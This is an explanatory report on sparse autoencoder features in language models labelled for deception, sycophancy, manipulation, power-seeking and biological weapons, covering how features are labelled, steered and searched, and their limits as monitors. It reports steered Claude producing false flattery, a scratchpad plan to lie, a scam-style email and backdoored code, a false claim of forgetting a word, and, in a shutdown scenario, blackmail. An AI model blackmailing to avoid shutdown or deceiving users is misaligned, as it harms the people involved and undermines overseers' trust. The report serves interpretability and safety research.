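# Deception, sycophancy, manipulation and power-seeking features in language model dictionaries

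## What a dictionary feature is and how it gets its label

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large set. Researchers call the set a dictionary and each component a feature, and they give many features a short label in plain words. Some labels concern people deceiving others, insincere praise, biding one's time or biological weapons.

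A feature that fired whenever a model tried to mislead its user would be useful for AI safety, because a developer could monitor it or turn it down. Whether any feature behaves like that depends on what a feature is mechanically and how it got its label.

### Activations and neurons

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers. Most of the dictionaries relevant to this report are built from the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so the vector holds the sum of what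 the earlier layers have added.

A typical neuron, meaning a single unit inside a layer, is active in several unrelated contexts rather than standing for one concept. This property is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) rightly presents as a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular.

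If that is right, researchers should look for directions, which need not line up with neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic checked this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They compared a random sample of SAE features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Random features were also easier to interpret than random neurons, both when people inspected 50 of each and when another model scored 100 of each.

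### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, and the feature "fires" on a token when this number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as well as it can:

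$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of the same length as $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one more learned offset. $M$ is the width of the dictionary, usually far larger than the number of dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

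$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with feature activation at a rate set by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the direction vectors to match, without making anything sparser.

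A three-dimensional toy case shows the arithmetic. Let $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1, 0.5)$, and let the dictionary hold only two features, with directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder weights equal the directions, both encoder offsets are −0.5 and the decoder offset is zero. Then:

- $f_1 = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$
- $f_2 = 0.6 + 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.5$
- $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 1.5\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.5\,\mathbf{d}_2 = (1.5, 0.3, 0.4)$

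The reconstruction error is $(0.5, 0.7, 0.1)$, with squared length 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is $0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95$.

Real dictionaries also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

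Later designs change the sparsity part, partly because the penalty above systematically shrinks activations that should be large. In Google DeepMind's open suite, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), each feature has a learned threshold. The JumpReLU function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, however strongly they fire. Another variant, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest activations. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" to distinguish the direction an SAE has learned from the concept a model may actually use. Other researchers call the same units features.

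Neither loss refers to deception or any other concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features, and researchers hope those features will be interpretable.

### From top-activating texts to a label

Training therefore produces a long list of numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text, record where the feature fires, and read the passages where it fires most strongly, called the top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 for each feature, with the firing tokens highlighted, and also drew random samples from lower bands of activation. Their texts came from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and contained none of the human-and-assistant dialogue that Claude normally handles, so a feature that mattered mainly in conversation might have shown up poorly.

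A person can label a feature by reading twenty passages and writing a phrase, but nobody can do this for 34 million features, so a second language model usually does it. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in Anthropic's longer list of safety-relevant features. For GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) combined their own reading with explanations from OpenAI's o3 model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used web text and real chat logs, and also listed the vocabulary items that each feature's direction most promotes as output.

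Careful labelling involves testing a proposed label on new inputs. Researchers first saw one Claude feature fire on a misspelled variable in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on misspelled English, so "code error" replaced "typo" as its label. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four simple features from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched their labels well, and weaker ones less well.

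That scale measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The team had much more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect deception, because it could fire only on deceptive text and still miss most deceptive text.

Many published labels have had no such scrutiny. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, offers machine-written labels for several open dictionaries. It has regenerated the labels for Gemma Scope, so a feature's label can change even when the feature stays the same. One feature of a Llama dictionary is labeled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which describes no obvious concept. A small Gemini model wrote that label, and Neuronpedia shows it without a score.

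Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead start from text that people have already tagged. Using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature fired, used that share to predict the post's tags, and kept the pairs of feature and tag that agreed best. These labels rest on human judgement and come with a measure of how well they fit, but the method can only find concepts that have a tagged dataset.

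Apart from checks on favoured output words, all these methods describe what makes a feature fire but don't show how the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues warn that dataset examples "do not establish causal links", since a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. On two prompts they studied closely, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much removing it changed the output was only about 0.12.

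*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder weights determine when the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what it then adds to the residual stream. The two vectors may relate to different concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features whose decoder direction favours a coherent group of output words is near zero in the first layers and above 50% in the last. Features in the early layers mostly respond to input words. A label based on a feature's top-activating text therefore describes when the feature fires, but finding out what it does when it fires requires an intervention.

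### Clamping and adding a direction

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Researchers do this in two ways.

Clamping fixes one feature's activation at a chosen value $c$. In the method of Templeton and colleagues, the program first computes the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, then replaces $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with $c$ in the reconstruction, and finally adds $\mathbf{e}$ back unchanged. Keeping the error matters, because a model that ran on bare reconstructions would already be somewhat damaged before anyone touched a feature. Everything except the edited feature cancels out:

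$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{clamp}} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The alternative, which Wang and colleagues use on GPT-4o, adds a constant multiple $\alpha$ of the direction at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{add}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

With clamping, then, the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. With addition it is the same everywhere.

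In the toy example, suppose the highest activation ever observed for the second feature is 2. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum means $c = 10$. The feature's current activation is 0.5, so clamping adds 9.5 times its direction, and the new vector is $(2, 1, 0.5) + 9.5 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 6.7, 8.1)$. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 9.5$ would give the same result on this token. On a token where the activation was already 2, clamping would add only 8 times the direction, while addition would still add 9.5 times. Clamping to zero, called ablation, removes the feature's contribution. Adding a fixed multiple of the direction can't do this at every token because the feature's activation varies.

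The example also shows how large the intervention can be, since the vector's length goes from about 2.3 to 10.7. Templeton and colleagues typically needed values outside the observed range to get interesting results, and worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but a clamp can impose one, which pushes the vector the opposite way along the feature's direction. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token forever.

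Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared without converting them to a common scale. Wang and colleagues express strength relative to the typical size of an activation at the layer being steered. They started at 0.4, then tried values up to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values between 100 and 575.

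### Linear probes and AUROC

The main rival to a feature as a detector is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples of activations. In its common form, logistic regression, it computes

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

where training chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on, say, activations from dishonest answers and low on those from honest ones. Apart from the final squashing function, this is the same weighted sum as in an SAE's encoder. Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The difference lies in where the weights come from. Somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should detect and collect examples of it, whereas a dictionary may contain a useful direction that nobody thought to ask for.

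Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They pick the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, often 16 or 128 of them, and train a logistic regression on those features alone.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, if three dishonest answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six dishonest-honest pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a deployed monitor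 would raise.

### The dictionaries in use

Research on deceptive, sycophantic and power-seeking features relies heavily on five dictionaries or families of dictionaries. In the table, a base model is one trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant.

| Dictionary | Model version | Layer | Width (features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Assistant | Middle | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
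| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Base, then applied to assistant versions | Middle | About 2.1 million |
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2, mostly base | All layers of the 2B and 9B models; 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million; 131,000 for the 27B |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | All | About 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B | Assistant | 50 | Not stated; at least about 65,500 |

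Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its dictionary on a public collection of real chats and reports 121 active features on an average token. Its model card doesn't list the dictionary's width, so the table gives a lower bound based on Neuronpedia, which has a page for feature number 65517. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

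A concept's absence from one of these dictionaries is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries had orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire also removed about 3.5% of the features before release, counting both harmful and dead ones. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, and safety researchers can request the unfiltered version.

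## The features reported in Claude 3 Sonnet

Interest in deception and sycophancy features largely began with a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues published on 21 May 2024 and posted again as a preprint in May 2026. In the model's middle layer, they found features that seemed connected to ways an AI system might do harm, such as lying to users, flattering them, seeking power or helping with crime.

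The study's three dictionaries have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the 4-million-feature dictionary, 35% of the features are dead, and in the largest, all but about 12 million are dead.

Larger dictionaries split concepts into more specific features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Deception seems to have split in a similar way, since the team's longer list of safety-relevant features has no single entry for it. The largest dictionary has separate features for victims of deception, people tricking others, people or institutions misleading the public, and people who pretend to do things or lie about what they have done. At least eight features on the list concern biological weapons or engineered viruses, so a developer who monitored only one of them would cover only part of the topic.

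Rare concepts may have no feature. The team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough when asked. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only if the dictionary had around a billion working features. The dictionaries' training text also lacked conversations in Claude's usual format, as did the texts used to label the features, so a feature specific to Claude misleading a user would have had little chance to form.

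### How the team searched

The team usually started by giving Claude a sentence about a concept, then looked at which features fired most strongly on particular tokens and read their machine-written labels. A single prompt often activated features for punctuation, syntax or individual words, so they also used sets of prompts and kept only the features that fired on all of them. They then dropped any feature that also fired on a set of negative prompts. Claude 3 models wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good.

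"Scaling Monosemanticity" found one feature, which responds to insecure code, by fitting a linear classifier to feature activity on a small collection of safe and vulnerable programs. It found others by looking at the features whose directions were closest to that of a feature already identified.

All these methods pick features by what they fire on or by what they resemble. The team also used attribution, which estimates how much a feature pushes the model towards one next token, $A$, over another, $B$:

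$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the scores the model gives the two tokens, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how the gap between them changes with the activations. The team applied this to a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, at the point where Claude had written "I" and was about to write "cannot". The feature with the largest attribution was a general harm feature, which fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

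By this estimate, a feature that sounds dangerous contributed to Claude's refusal. Reducing its activation to make the model safer might lead to fewer refusals.

### What the features fire on

The table lists the main features that Templeton and colleagues link to sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and crime. Its descriptions come from the published sample passages.

| Feature | Dictionary | Texts on which it fires strongly |
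|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1M | Dialogue in which people hail a leader as handsome and strong, toast the emperor Nero, or tell a master that his wisdom is unquestionable |
| Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | 34M | Characters who say that they too are orphans, drink, are Jewish or have braces |
| Sarcastic praise | 34M | Forum users mocking someone's supposed intellect or market insight |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M | Covert operations, donations under a pseudonym, secret laws and court orders |
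| Influence and manipulation | 34M | Tips for staying on a boss's radar, getting into people's heads, or winning back an official's favour |
| Treacherous turns | 34M | A company buyer's bait-and-switch, websites that bring in adverts once they dominate, a prosecutor free to break a promise after a confession |
| Biding time and hiding strength | 34M | An army too weak to fight back yet, and characters who wait years for revenge |
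| Self-improving AI | 34M | Online arguments about machines that program or improve themselves |
| Scam emails | 34M | Messages offering huge money transfers, jokes imitating them, and people discussing spam |
| Developing biological weapons | 34M | Explanations of why certain disease agents could serve as weapons or appeal to terrorists |
| General harm | Not stated | Drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse |

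Nearly all of this material is about people. AI safety researchers use "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, but the sample passages for that feature are about businesses, a prosecutor and an unreliable partner. The longer list describes the feature as people revealing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the passages better.

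The biological weapons feature also has two labels. It is labeled "Developing biological weapons" beside its examples and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the longer list. A developer who read only the first label might expect the feature to flag requests for instructions for making such weapons, but the published examples look more like newspaper articles about bioterrorism, which fit the second label better.

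The empathy feature shows how much judgement goes into calling a feature safety-relevant. The team lists it under deception and social manipulation and also discusses it under sycophancy, presumably because an assistant that claims to share a user's experiences is saying something untrue to win their favour. But a character who notices someone's braces and says "I have braces, too" isn't doing anything wrong.

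*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the study, argues that labels based on a feature's strongest examples can give a false sense of security. According to the notes, the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature fires. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they argue that the largest ones affect the model most. That is a reasonable answer for steering, but people using features for monitoring also have to decide how strong an activation should trigger an alarm. The team checked the labels of four features at different activation strengths, but none of those features is on the safety list.

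The researchers were more encouraged by how far some features generalised. The insecure-code feature fires on code with security flaws and on abstract discussion of them. It also fires on pictures of people getting round security measures, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. The feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. The hope is that a dictionary trained on plenty of discussion of a danger will also have a feature that fires on real instances of it. For lying, this generality would also be a problem, because a monitor couldn't use a feature that fires equally on a lie and on a story about a liar to distinguish between them.

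### Turning the features up

To see whether the features affected Claude's writing, the team clamped them.

In the sycophancy demonstration, a user claims to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asks what Claude thinks of it. Claude normally replies that this is an old idiom, traces it back to at least the 1800s and explains what it means. With the sycophantic praise feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, Claude calls the saying brilliant, predicts that it will enter the annals of history and tells the user, "You are an unmatched genius". It also accepts the user's false claim to have invented the saying, so a feature for extravagant compliments changed the facts in the answer as well as the tone.

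For the secrecy feature, the team gave Claude a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before replying. When they set the feature to 5 times its maximum activation, Claude used the scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. However, the feature is not specific to lying, since it also fires on texts about anonymous giving.

The study groups five features under deception, power-seeking and manipulation, and publishes a steering transcript for only one of them, secrecy. Templeton and colleagues write that the features "really do seem to induce a corresponding behavior". They report that steering worked for the self-improving AI feature but give no details. They describe no steering results for the other three features in the group (manipulation, treacherous turns and biding time) or for the separate biological weapons feature, so the evidence for those four is a label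 and some passages of text.

The scam-email demonstration clamped the feature to 10 times the maximum, the highest strength of the three. The user asks Claude to write an email asking someone for money. Claude normally refuses, on the grounds that it would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason. With the feature clamped, it writes an urgent appeal for $1,000,000, blames unforeseen circumstances and promises to repay everything with interest.

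In its announcement of the study, Anthropic describes this as a request for a scam email and says that the feature overcame Claude's harmlessness training. But the published prompt never mentions a scam, and plenty of people write honest emails asking relatives for money. The clamp removed a refusal that was arguably too cautious, and it also made Claude answer an ordinary request with a stereotypical scam email. The transcript doesn't show how Claude would have answered an openly fraudulent request under the same clamp.

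Some of the team's other demonstrations help in reading these three:

- With the insecure-code feature at 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that could write past the end of its reserved memory and never released that memory afterwards.
- With the backdoor feature turned up, Claude wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. It also added helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`, which a programmer trying to hide a backdoor would hardly do. The feature seems to have pushed Claude towards the subject of backdoors, with no attempt at concealment.
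- With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. The team found this unnerving. They stress that Claude would not necessarily say such things in normal operation, and compare the clamp to forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist strongly.
- With a feature for dialogue and assistants at *minus* 2 times its maximum, Claude answered "Who are you?" by saying that it was a person. That is false, and neither the feature's label nor its examples have anything to do with deception.

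Each of these results is a chosen transcript or a short description of one. The study gives no rates, so a reader can't tell how often the praise feature makes Claude endorse false claims. It also doesn't report clamping an unrelated feature to the same multiple, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the chosen feature rather than a result of pushing the model hard in any direction.

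The team made one comparison, with directions they built without a dictionary. They used seven cases where feature steering had already worked. For each, they subtracted Claude's average activations on one or two examples without the concept from its average on one or two examples with it. They then added this direction to the model's activations, adjusting its strength by hand.

A direction built from one or two examples worked about as well as the feature in two of the seven cases, gender bias awareness and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy and sycophantic praise, only the feature gave useful results. That makes it less likely that any roughly relevant direction would have worked. However, Templeton and colleagues picked the seven cases because features succeeded in them, and a direction built from so few examples is a weak baseline. They say that with more examples,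 this method might do as well as features or better.

### The word Claude said it had forgotten

In one case study, a user gives Claude a word and asks Claude to forget it. Claude can't, because the word is still in the conversation and the model can draw on the whole conversation each time it produces a token. Without steering, Claude falsely claims to have forgotten the word.

The researchers looked at which features were active just before Claude's final reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Its sample passages include a man in a terrible quandary, a forum user with mixed feelings about arbitration clauses, and another torn over a legal case involving Apple. The features with the most similar directions concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. Anthropic also mentions relationship breakups and divided loyalties.

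When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum before the final reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it can't forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

Neither feature was labelled as a deception feature. The second at least sounds like the opposite of deception, but few people would have guessed that the first was relevant. Templeton and colleagues make the same point in favour of dictionaries, arguing that nobody building a lie detector from labelled examples would have thought to collect stories about people facing a dilemma.

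The direction of the effect is also unexpected, because the conflict feature was already active when Claude was about to say something false, and increasing its activation made Claude tell the truth. A developer who assumed that any feature active during a lie should be suppressed would have turned this one down.

The case for using these features to detect lies is much weaker. The researchers already knew that the prompt reliably produced an untruth before they looked for active features. A feature that responds to any dilemma will presumably also fire when Claude is honestly weighing a hard question, and the study doesn't report how often it fires in truthful conversations.

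The untruth is also mild, because Claude is going along with a user's impossible request. A model that misleads someone in pursuit of its own goal might not use the same features.

### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues include more warnings about these findings than many later retellings do. Their main warning distinguishes between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

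A deception feature is evidence that the model represents the concept of deception. A model that learns to predict human writing has to represent lies somehow, because its training text is full of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. The team therefore didn't find the features surprising, and they don't think the features' existence should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. The secrecy transcript shows that Claude can produce a plan to lie when forced in that direction. Only the forgotten word example comes close to showing that Claude actually lies, and there anyone who knew how a transformer works could tell that the reply was untrue without looking inside the model.

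Anthropic likewise says that the existence of the praise feature doesn't mean that Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be", and that the research added no capabilities to the model.

Another experiment in the study shows that a list of active features could easily mislead. The team asked Claude simple questions about itself, such as how it was doing, how it felt and what was going on in its head. To remove features that respond to any question, they discarded those that also fired when a user asked about the weather. The strongest remaining features included ones for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, being trapped or confined, ghosts and souls, and people who give a positive but insincere answer when asked how they are.

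Templeton and colleagues offer ordinary explanations for those labels and reject the alarming reading that, together, they describe a captive and dishonest machine. Claude might use a feature for dangerous AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless, or features for emotion when it tells the user that it has none.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also names two ways its method could have misled the researchers. A dictionary might group ideas about dishonesty arbitrarily, so that a different dictionary would have led to different conclusions. A feature's effects later in the model might also not match what its top-activating examples suggest. The researchers had seen no sign of either problem, but they call the work very preliminary. They write that many of the features are plausible candidates for use in safety, but that the work doesn't show any of them to be useful in practice.

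"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists follow-up questions about which features become active when a user tricks Claude into ignoring its safety training, when someone questions Claude about its goals, and when developers deliberately train a model to misbehave on a hidden signal. Another question is whether suppressing particular features could give high assurance that Claude would not help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

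## Ways of searching a dictionary for a harmful behaviour

Researchers looking for the features behind a model's lies or flattery first draw up a shortlist, and they never test the features left off it.

### Reading what is active on a prompt

The most direct method, and the main one the Claude 3 Sonnet team used, is to run a relevant prompt and read the labels of the most active features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks. Deception is rarely expressed in a single word, so it's harder to know which token to inspect.

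A bigger problem is that the most active features may have little to do with the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, the model has to connect Bryant to California and then California to Sacramento. They removed each active feature one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The California feature was in the top five by effect but 97th by activation.

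They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Still, a model about to mislead someone about a loan will presumably have many active features for loans, grammar and chat format, and the feature that leads it to give a false answer could be far down the list.

### Searching the labels

If a dictionary has machine-written labels, a researcher can search them for words like "deception" or "manipulation". This takes seconds and doesn't require running the model. But it only finds features whose labels contain the right word. Such a search would have missed the inner-conflict feature that made Claude admit it had not forgotten a word.

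A feature with an accurate label can also fail to fire on text that matches it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts on which a feature fired, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, they found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves.

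That is a failure rate of about 6%, but Tian and colleagues had excluded most of the dictionary's features, including rare ones, and this probably favoured simple features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. One known reason a feature fails to fire is absorption, where a general mathematics feature doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires instead, and a general deception feature could miss fraud in the same way.

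Labels are also poor at separating features that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes several features related to desperation, tested in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Turning up one of the features made it resort to blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. The feature that caused blackmail fed into later features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for talking about it.

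The same team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and the team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from top-activating examples alone. Information about the output words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately hard, but most labels are based on top-activating examples, which were barely better than guessing in this test.

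### Ranking features on contrast pairs

A researcher can use labelled examples to score every feature without reading the features' own labels. The examples are often contrast pairs, such as a deceptive and an honest answer to the same question. The researcher records each feature's activation on every text, often taking the highest value at any token. The feature's score is its average on the deceptive texts minus its average on the honest ones.

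Here is an invented case with four pairs and three features:

| Feature | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Difference in means | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.67 |
| B | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.71 |
| C | 9, 10, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 10, 9 | 0 | 0 |

Feature C is the most active overall, so it would lead a list sorted by activation, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of answer. The difference in means puts B first because of a single text. Cohen's d divides that difference by the typical spread within the two groups:

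$$d = \frac{\bar{f}_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar{f}_{\text{honest}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{deceptive}}^2 + s_{\text{honest}}^2}{2}}$$

This form of $s$ applies to groups of equal size. For A, $s$ is about 0.82, and for B it is about 7.07, so A moves to the top. Feature B may still be useful, because it might respond to a rare form of deception that occurs in only one of the pairs. A ranking by Cohen's d would place such a feature low.

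A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature will change behaviour either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal for steering models across several tasks. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that few Gemma 2 features both matched the words that activated them and strongly promoted those words in the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, their steering score at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with 1.075 for prompting the model.

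### Inserting the giveaway words

Two sets of texts nearly always differ in more than the behaviour of interest. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for features that researchers had taken to represent reasoning. They compared written-out reasoning with general web text and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, inserted a few of them into unrelated web text, and checked whether the feature's activation rose.

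Inserting tokens raised activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. In their main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They used a language model to hypothesise what each feature responded to, then to write text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. This produced both kinds of counterexample for every feature. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems. None met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

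Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty contributes to this. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue word, which adds 2 units along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies from text to text and spreads 2 units of length evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, giving each 0.2. In their simplified model, the penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the cue shrinks to 1.5 and the reasoning disappears.

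The result applies only to single features in the models tested, so reasoning could still be spread over many features. The two sets of texts were also quite different, so closely matched pairs might work better.

Deception features need the same check because examples of deception have their own vocabulary. If the deceptive half of a dataset contains instructions to lie, or characters who "secretly" do things and "pretend" to be someone else, the top-ranked feature may respond only to those words. A researcher can insert "secretly" into a recipe and see whether the feature fires, then rewrite a lie as a plain statement and see whether it stops firing. The second test matters more for monitoring because a lie may contain no words that mark it as one. For example, "The meeting is on Tuesday" may be a lie or the truth depending on the information the model has.

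### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Sometimes a model starts to misbehave after extra training, and researchers still have the earlier version. Wang and colleagues turned this into a search procedure for GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned on bad advice:

1. Run both versions on the same 44 prompts and record the average activation of each feature.
2. Sort the 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
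3. Steer with each of these, looking for features that cause misbehaviour in the original model when turned up and reduce it in the fine-tuned model when turned down.
4. Read the top-activating texts of the features that pass, and label them.

The team labelled features last, so a feature didn't need a suspicious label to be tested. They ended up with ten features, several of which represent malicious or sarcastic characters.

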